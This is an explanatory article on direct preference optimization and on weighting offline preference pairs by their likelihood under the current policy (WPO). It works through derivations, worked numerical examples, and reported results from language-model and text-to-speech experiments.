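# Weighting offline preference data by policy likelihood in direct preference optimization

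## Direct preference optimization, its implicit reward and offline data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, in each of which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training shifts the model toward responses like the better ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons, then use it to score text the language model generates and adjust the language model based on those scores. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor any generation during training. Developers can collect comparisons once and reuse them for many models, which keeps costs down. However, much of the training text then comes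 from models other than the one being trained, and a family of methods tries to correct for this by weighting each comparison.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

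Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ for the first tokens of the response. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) match the text so far to the state and the next token to the action. The formulas use logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, because response probabilities are extremely small. If each token of a 200-token response has probability one half, the whole response has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$.

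DPO involves two policies, the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. The data consist of *preference pairs*, each containing a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose").

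### From preferences to a loss

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

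Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, and the whole derivation depends on this.

The starting point is the objective that RLHF already uses. It seeks the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

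$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

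This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term, dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term can shrink, and it reaches zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e$, about 2.7.

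Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains only policies. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the observed labels yields the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

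$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary binary classification. Each pair requires four numbers, the log probabilities of its two responses under each of the two policies.

### The implicit reward

The expression $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$ plays the same role in the DPO loss as a reward model's score does in RLHF. This is why it is called the *implicit reward*, and why the 2023 paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has both policies can use it to score a response, rank two responses and count how often the ranking agrees with human labels, without training a network to output scores.

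Writing the reward as a log ratio loses no generality as long as the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each group of reward functions equivalent in this sense contains exactly one that can be written as a log ratio.

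The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and, later in training, the preferred response is $e^5$ (about 148) times as probable as under the reference policy, while the dispreferred one is 148 times less probable. Their implicit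 rewards are then 0.5 and −0.5, the predicted chance of the correct preference is 73%, and the factor has dropped to 0.27.

DPO already has a built-in weight, and removing it can make the model's output degenerate, according to Rafailov and colleagues. But that weight depends on how well the pair is ranked relative to the reference policy, not on how likely the current policy is to produce either response. A response can become thousands of times more probable during training and still be one the policy will almost never write. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports how much a response's probability relative to the reference can differ from its probability under the policy itself. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

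### Whose responses the loss averages over

In the RLHF objective, the expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, so the text that receives feedback changes as the policy changes. In the DPO loss, the expectation is over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make this explicit by rewriting the loss as an average over two responses drawn from a "behavior policy" $\mu$, or *data source*, meaning the model or models that wrote the data. The trained policy appears inside the logarithm but doesn't determine which responses enter the average, so a pair the current policy is likely to write counts as much as a pair it is very unlikely to write.

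This difference in averaging does not matter in an ideal case. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the fit recovers the optimal reward, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss have the same best policy, as both the 2023 paper and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note. So if the policy can match every preference probability at once, positive weights on the pairs do not change the optimum. Weights matter when data are finite, the model cannot fit everything or training stops early, which covers all practical training. The average then determines which errors training corrects first and which it leaves uncorrected.

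Pairs are *on-policy* when the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, wrote both responses, and *off-policy* when the responses came from another distribution. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these terms from "online" and "offline", which describe whether new data arrive during training or the dataset stays fixed. In DPO the two distinctions mostly coincide, since a fixed dataset becomes off-policy as soon as the policy changes. The Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues fall in between. Once, before training, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. These pairs are on-policy at the first step and become slightly less so with each later step.

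In the 2023 paper's recipe, the reference policy generates the responses, but the paper's larger experiments used responses from other models. The summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from an unidentified large model. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses. This brings the policy closer to the data source but doesn't make the two identical.

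UltraFeedback, a dataset widely used for DPO, deliberately departs much further from the recipe. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of Llama 2 and the much weaker Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They drew four models at random for each instruction, which gave 255,864 responses, and GPT-4 scored every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They wanted the responses to differ in style and quality so that a reward model could not simply learn to favor one model family's style. To vary the responses further, they also prompted each model with a randomly chosen principle. The responses therefore come from a mixture of 17 models under many different hidden instructions, and no single model gives the probabilities with which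 they were sampled.

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a version of this dataset reduced to about 63,000 pairs, none written by the model they were training. They object that DPO weights all these pairs equally. They propose weighted preference optimization, which gives more weight to pairs that are more probable under the current policy.

Statistics has a standard way to compute an average over one distribution from samples of another, and much of the argument about weighting refers to it. For any quantity $f(y)$, the *importance-sampling identity* states that

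$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can produce. The fraction is the *importance ratio*. Take two possible responses, A and B, where $f$ is 1 for A and 2 for B. The data source writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy would write A 40% of the time and B 60%. The policy's true average is $0.4\times1+0.6\times2=1.6$. An unweighted average over the data gives $0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$, which is too low because the data contain too little of B. The importance ratios are $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for A and $0.6/0.2=3$ for B, and the weighted average is $0.8\times0.5\times1+0.2\times3\times2=1.6$, as it should be.

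A preference pair contains two responses, so its ratio is the product of two such fractions. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's loss by this product. They show that the average weighted loss over stored pairs equals, in expectation, the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. Their proof assumes that the reference policy generated the data and that the current and reference policies assign nonzero probability to the same set of responses.

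### Over-optimization

Many experiments include three related methods alongside DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed margin, so that a pair with a unanimous label does not push the reward difference toward infinity. SimPO uses the average log probability per token as its reward, which removes the reference policy from the loss. It also requires the preferred response to have a higher reward than the other by a set margin. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. It learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs.

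Methods that fit a reward and push a policy toward it share a failure called *over-optimization*, in which further training raises the fitted reward, or the distance from the reference policy, while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure for separate reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. This model labelled the data for a second, proxy reward model, and they tracked the gold score while optimizing against the proxy.

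DPO has no separate proxy reward model to exploit, and the 2023 paper left open whether a slight late decline in its dialogue results was also overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss) at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

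Win rates rose at first and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy increased. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak regularization, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was largest for the smallest model, and it was smaller for IPO than for the other two methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, but a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward in ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate.

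Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to poor coverage. The preference pairs include only a minuscule part of all possible responses, so many different policies reach the same minimum loss, and some of them put high probability on responses that nobody compared. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, and nothing enforces it on the intermediate policies during training.

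## The case for weighting pairs by their likelihood under the current policy

Zhou and colleagues want to simulate on-policy data using offline pairs, without generating new text. WPO keeps the pairs, the labels and the DPO loss, and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight computed from the current policy's probabilities for the two responses.

### The dataset as a lookup table

The derivation is a thought experiment that uses the stored dataset only for its labels. Treat the dataset as a table that returns a label for any pair it contains and nothing for any other pair. New training data then come from repeating three steps:

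1. Draw a prompt at random from the dataset.
2. Sample two responses to it, independently, from the current policy.
3. Look the two responses up. If the dataset contains that pair for that prompt, keep it with its stored label. Otherwise discard it.

The policy itself has produced every pair that survives, and nobody has had to label anything new. Suppose the dataset has $N$ prompts with one pair each. The probability that one round yields a particular stored pair is

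$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot 2\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where the 2 appears because the policy can produce the responses in either order. Both $1/N$ and 2 are the same for every pair. How often a pair turns up in the simulated data, relative to the others, therefore depends only on the product of its two response probabilities. If the policy gives the stored responses to one prompt probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, two samples match the stored pair 24% of the time. If it gives the responses to another prompt 0.4 and 0.03, they match 2.4% of the time, and the first pair appears ten times as often in the simulated data.

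Nobody runs this simulation, because almost every round would end in a rejection. For two 200-token responses whose tokens each have probability one half, a match would occur about once in $10^{120}$ attempts. But the expected result is easy to write down. Averaging the DPO loss over the surviving pairs amounts to averaging it over the stored pairs with weights proportional to those products, which gives the WPO loss:

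$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Zhou and colleagues detach the weights from the gradient, so each training step treats them as constants. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss without learning any preference, by making both responses so improbable that the weight approached zero. The weights still change between steps because the policy changes. A pair's weight can start high and fall as training makes the dispreferred response less likely.

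The simulated data resemble on-policy data only in their proportions. The third step discards any response that is not in the offline dataset, even one the policy would often write. The weight also does not include the responses' probability under the data source, which would be the denominator of an importance ratio.

### Length normalization

Taken literally, the product of probabilities is useless for text of ordinary length. If every token has probability one half, a 100-token response is about $10^{30}$ times as probable as a 200-token one, and a few short pairs would take up nearly the whole loss. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the average log probability per token. For a response of $n$ tokens to which the policy gives the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, each in the light of the text before it, the weight is

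$$w(x,y)=\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\big)^{1/n}$$

In the example this is 0.5 for both responses.

This fix weakens the connection to the thought experiment. Suppose each token in one 200-token response has probability 0.5 and each token in another has probability 0.4. The policy is about $2\times10^{19}$ times as likely to write the first response, yet its normalized weight is only 1.25 times as large. Normalization keeps responses of equal length in the same order but greatly shrinks the differences between them, and it can reorder responses of different lengths. The derivation therefore gives a reason to favor likelier pairs but does not determine how much more weight they should get, and the weights used in practice are a practical compromise.

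### Weight alignment

A second difficulty is that a policy is more certain in some contexts than in others. After a question with one correct answer, the next token may have a probability near 1. In the middle of a story, a hundred tokens may be equally good, each with a probability of 0.01. A response sampled from the policy would get a weight near 1 in the first context and 0.01 in the second, although it would be equally on-policy in both.

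Zhou and colleagues want the policy's own samples to receive weights near 1 whatever the prompt, an adjustment they call *weight alignment*. The direct way would be to sample a fresh response to each prompt and divide by its weight, but this brings back the generation that offline training avoids. They use the full distribution over next tokens instead, which the model computes anyway at every position. *Greedy alignment* divides each token's probability by that of the most probable token:

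$$w_{\text{greedy}}(x,y)=\Big(\frac{p_1}{m_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{m_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{m_n}\Big)^{1/n},\qquad m_t=\max_v q_t(v)$$

Here $q_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$. A response made up of the top choice at every position gets a weight of exactly 1, and no response gets more. *Sampled alignment*, the version WPO uses by default, divides by the sum of the squared probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

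$$w_{\text{sampled}}(x,y)=\Big(\frac{p_1}{s_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{s_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{s_n}\Big)^{1/n},\qquad s_t=\sum_v q_t(v)^2$$

The sum of the squared token probabilities is the average probability of a sampled token. A token with probability $p$ is sampled a fraction $p$ of the time, so it contributes $p \cdot p = p^2$ to the average.

Take a position with three possible tokens, of probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum of squares is $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$, so sampled alignment gives the three tokens ratios of 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. Weighted by how often the policy picks each token, these ratios average exactly 1. But the weight of a response averages logarithms, and the average log probability of the policy's own tokens is

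$$0.5\log0.5+0.3\log0.3+0.2\log0.2\approx-1.03$$

Subtracting $\log0.38\approx-0.97$ leaves an average log weight of about −0.06. A long response sampled from such positions will therefore have a weight near $e^{-0.06}\approx0.94$, and a pair of them about 0.88. The shortfall is general, because the average of a set of logarithms is always below the logarithm of the average unless all the values are equal. Alignment therefore centres the weights of the policy's own samples near 1, though slightly below it, and the distance depends on the context:

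| Next-token probabilities | No alignment | Greedy alignment | Sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 100 tokens at 0.01 each | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

*Typical weight of a long response that the policy itself samples, if every position has the distribution shown.*

Without alignment the typical weight varies by a factor of 67 across these contexts. With sampled alignment it varies by a factor of 1.2.

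### Two pairs weighted from start to finish

Now move a little probability to a fourth, unusual token, so that every position has the distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01. The sum of squares barely changes, to 0.376. Consider two pairs of very short responses, four tokens each, with these token probabilities under the current policy:

- **Pair A**, in the policy's usual style: the preferred response has 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.19 and the dispreferred one 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3.
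- **Pair B**, from a model with different habits: the preferred response has 0.5, 0.01, 0.3, 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.3, 0.5, 0.01, 0.19.

For the preferred response in pair A, the product of the token probabilities is 0.01425. Its fourth root is 0.346, and dividing that by 0.376 gives an aligned weight of 0.92. The dispreferred response has a weight of 1.03, so the pair's weight, the product of the two, is about 0.95. In pair B, the responses have weights of 0.17 and 0.35, and the pair's weight is 0.057.

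| Weight of the pair | Pair A | Pair B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of response probabilities | 0.00032 | 0.0000000043 | 75,000 |
| After length normalization | 0.13 | 0.0081 | 17 |
| With greedy alignment | 0.54 | 0.032 | 17 |
| With sampled alignment | 0.95 | 0.057 | 17 |

Alignment does not change the ratio between these two pairs, because every position has the same distribution. Alignment matters when pairs come from contexts in which the policy's certainty differs.

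The weight then multiplies the factor that DPO already applies to each pair. At the first step that factor is 0.5 for every pair, and WPO changes it to 0.47 for pair A and 0.03 for pair B. Suppose that later, with the weights unchanged, the implicit reward ranks pair A correctly (a factor of 0.27) and pair B incorrectly (0.9). Plain DPO would give pair B more influence, but under WPO pair A still has about five times as much influence as pair B (0.26 against 0.05).

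The argument for WPO is that a comparison between two responses the policy will almost never write has little bearing on what it does write, so fitting it wastes part of the update. But a preferred response may be unlikely because it is better than what the policy usually writes. For example, a small policy may assign low probability to some of GPT-4's best answers in UltraFeedback. The weight is low whether an answer is better or just in an unfamiliar style, so only experiments can settle whether downweighting unlikely pairs helps more than it hurts.

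### The weights in public code

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after pretraining, added WPO in version 0.12 as a single option of the DPO trainer, `use_weighting` (TRL, *Major and breaking changes*). Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives the option's formula with sampled alignment and recommends $\beta=0.01$ to reproduce the WPO paper. The option is off by default and the trainer's default $\beta$ is 0.1, so someone who only turns on weighting trains with ten times the paper's $\beta$ (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer*). The trainer doesn't support weighting with two of its losses, both based on optimal transport.

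Neither manual gives an upper limit on the weights, which makes the method hard to reproduce exactly. The formula with sampled alignment allows values well above 1. In the four-token example, a pair of responses made up entirely of top choices would have a weight of about 1.77. If the top token had probability 0.1 and 900 others had 0.001 each, the weight would be about 84. An implementation that caps the pair's weight at 1 would treat all such pairs as plain DPO does, so weighting could only reduce a pair's influence. Without a cap, weighting could also make highly predictable text count for much more.

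### Offline results from 2024

Zhou and colleagues used the UltraFeedback pairs to test WPO on a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on example answers and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. With offline data, replacing DPO with WPO raised this rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama.

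These figures are averages over training runs, so they are more reliable than a score from a single checkpoint. The project's code repository, *Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO)* by wzhouad, lists scores for individual released models, which give some idea of the noise. The Llama checkpoint trained on offline data matches the average of 33.8%, while the Mistral one scored 25.4%, a point above its average. The choice of prompts also adds noise. For a win rate near 24% on 805 prompts, the standard error is roughly 1.5 points, although comparing two methods on the same prompts cancels part of it. Given this noise, the overall gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points look solid, at least for this judge and these two models.

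The separate contributions are less certain. On Mistral, Zhou and colleagues compared the forms of the weight:

| Training on the offline pairs | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, no weights | 20.6% |
| WPO without alignment | 22.0% |
| WPO with greedy alignment | 23.0% |
| WPO with sampled alignment | 24.4% |

Noise could account for much of each step, but the order matches the argument's prediction. Taken at face value, the length-normalized likelihood alone added 1.4 of the 3.8 points, and alignment added the other 2.4. On that reading, more than half of WPO's advantage on this model came from correcting for the policy's varying certainty, a correction the lookup-table derivation does not include.

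Zhou and colleagues also added the weights to IPO, SimPO and KTO, and win rates rose with all three, so the benefit is not tied to DPO's logistic loss. The SimPO result is informative because SimPO's reward is already the average log probability per token under the policy. That reward is used to rank the responses in a pair, whereas the WPO weight sets how much the pair counts, and the gain suggests that the reward does not replace the weight. KTO has no pairs, so the natural weight is that of a single response rather than a product of two.

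WPO adds almost no computation, since the pass through the model that DPO requires already produces the probabilities WPO needs. However, its better win rate with a GPT-4 judge did not carry over to the OpenLLM leaderboard, a collection of tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with fixed answers. WPO's average there was below DPO's in all four settings (both models, each trained on offline data and on a mixture of offline and on-policy data). These results give little reason to add the weights when the main concern is factual or mathematical accuracy.

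The absolute scores are now dated. AlpacaEval 2 compares models with a baseline from 2023, and using a different starting model could soon change the score more than the weights did. In the same repository, wzhouad reports 56.0% for Gemma-2-9B trained with WPO on offline data, 22 points above the Llama model. There is no DPO run to compare it with, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of weighting.

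### A test in speech synthesis

An independent comparison in a different field, text-to-speech, gave less favourable results. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared DPO, WPO and two other losses for training two models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. These models predict speech tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words. In each pair, the preferred response was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger synthesizer, Qwen3-TTS, and the dispreferred response was the trained model's own attempt.

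The main measure was the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the generated speech. Before preference training, the error rate on LibriTTS was 3.87% for CosyVoice and 9.50% for GPT-SoVITS, and on SEED, the second test set, it was 4.27% for both. The direct training route used complete expert responses throughout. The alternative "bridge" route began with responses that the expert started and the trained model finished, then moved to complete expert responses and fresh attempts by the model.

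| Model and expert | Route | LibriTTS, DPO | LibriTTS, WPO | SEED, DPO | SEED, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | Direct | 4.59 | 4.81 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, human | Bridge | 4.26 | 4.18 | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | Direct | 3.27 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | Bridge | 4.27 | 4.29 | 3.48 | 3.79 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | Direct | 18.12 | 13.03 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
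| GPT-SoVITS, human | Bridge | 9.50 | 9.49 | 4.87 | 5.49 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | Direct | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | Bridge | 7.01 | 7.46 | 4.64 | 4.35 |

*Word error rates in percent at $\beta=0.1$; lower is better.*

WPO had the lower error rate in 7 of the 16 comparisons and DPO in 9. Most differences are small, and the figures are point estimates without a test of significance. The one large gap favours WPO. When GPT-SoVITS learned directly from human recordings, DPO nearly doubled its LibriTTS error rate, while WPO also raised it, but by less.

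Changing the loss itself made a clearer difference. With human recordings and direct training, DPO and WPO both made CosyVoice less intelligible. APO-zero and NCA, which score the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, reduced its LibriTTS error rate to 3.73% and 3.76%. DPO rewards only the difference between the two responses, so its loss can fall while both become less probable, and WPO's weighting of pairs does not change this. On a fixed set of expert recordings, every recording became less probable after DPO and after WPO, while nearly all became more probable after APO-zero and NCA.

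With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value in the original WPO experiments, both methods broke down. CosyVoice's LibriTTS error rate rose to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO. WPO changed the model less, lowering the average log probability per token of its original outputs by 8.4, compared with 22.3 under DPO. But this was still far too much change to keep the speech intelligible.

Several features of the design make this a weak test of the 2024 claim. One response in every pair came from the model itself, so the pairs differed less in how on-policy they were than UltraFeedback pairs do. Vu and colleagues also describe a length-normalized weight without alignment, the variant that gained least on Mistral. A typical pair would have started with a weight of about 0.005, based on the average log probabilities they report for CosyVoice. Their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels a scale factor shared by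 all pairs, but not differences in weight that merely reflect how predictable a passage of speech is.

The DPO runs also used likelihood weighting. In the main experiments, Vu and colleagues multiplied every loss by an additional weight based on how probable the preferred response was compared with the model's own attempt at the same text. That comparison is the direct form of alignment, which WPO approximates to avoid sampling. The weight was highest for responses of intermediate likelihood and fell to zero at both extremes.

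They tested this extra weight separately by replacing it with a constant and with a weight that increased linearly with relative likelihood. With DPO, the error rate was 4.1% for both replacements and 4.3% for the original. The linear weight is the closest of the three to WPO's idea, although it considers only the preferred response. It did no better on error rate than the constant, which is equivalent to no weighting, and was very slightly worse on speaker similarity and predicted speech quality.

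## The case for dividing by the likelihood under the data source

The importance ratio divides a response's probability under the policy by its probability under the data source. WPO uses only the numerator. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that weighting by the numerator alone cannot give an average over the policy's own responses. Their method uses the full ratio to retrain a separate reward model during RLHF.

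The objection starts from the probability of finding a given labelled pair in the data. It has four factors: the probability of the prompt, of each of the two responses, and of the label once the responses are fixed. If a different model writes the responses, the prompts and the labellers' taste stay the same, so two of the four factors cancel:

$$\frac{p(x)\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

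Dropping the denominator is harmless if it is the same for every pair, because a constant factor rescales the whole loss without changing the pairs' relative influence. The likelihood weight is therefore exact only for a uniform data source, one that writes every response with equal probability. Ackermann and colleagues add that WPO's rescaled weights have the same flaw. Weight alignment divides by a quantity computed from the current policy, so it still doesn't account for the data source.

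### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the data source and the policy write with different frequencies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Share under the policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Importance ratio | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Data weighted by the ratio | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Data weighted by likelihood | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

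The last row is the product of the first two (0.12, 0.09 and 0.05) divided by the total, 0.26. Likelihood weighting moves the data toward the policy's distribution but leaves a large gap. C is the policy's most common response, at 50%, but gets only 19% of the weight. Excluding pairs of identical responses, comparisons of B with C make up 11% of the data and would make up 48% of the policy's own pairs. Likelihood weighting raises their share to only 21%.

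Likelihood weights can also make a good dataset worse. If the policy has the same frequencies as the data source, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the data are already on-policy and every pair should count equally. The ratio does this because it is 1 for every pair. Likelihood weights change the shares to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which exaggerates the share of whatever the policy already writes most. Length normalization makes this effect much milder for real text but doesn't remove it.

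This argument concerns what the weights estimate, not whether they help. Ackermann and colleagues call the likelihood weight a reasonable heuristic and describe its gains over DPO in their experiments as consistent. But in their main results, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and did worse in the other three.

### Counting rows or counting distinct responses

The lookup-table derivation in WPO gives a good reason not to divide by the source likelihood. The dataset is used only to supply labels, and the table has one entry for each distinct response. If the data consist of 600 copies of A, 300 of B and 100 of C, the table has three entries. Sampling from the policy and looking up each result gives A, B and C in the proportions 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Averaging over the three entries, weighted by their likelihoods under the policy, gives the same proportions. There is no need to divide by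 the source likelihood because the table doesn't record the source's frequencies. If the data contained only A and B, the same procedure would give 0.40 and 0.60, which is the policy restricted to the responses in the table.

Ackermann and colleagues treat each row of the dataset as a random draw from the source, so a response that the source writes often enters the average often. The lookup-table calculation counts each distinct response once. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ only when some responses repeat more than others, as happens with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. The WPO loss runs over rows, so in that case it gives the last line of the table above. Getting the lookup-table result would require removing the duplicates first or, equivalently, dividing each row's weight by the number of copies of its response. But that count is an estimate of how often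 the source writes the response, so removing duplicates amounts to restoring the division by the likelihood under the source.

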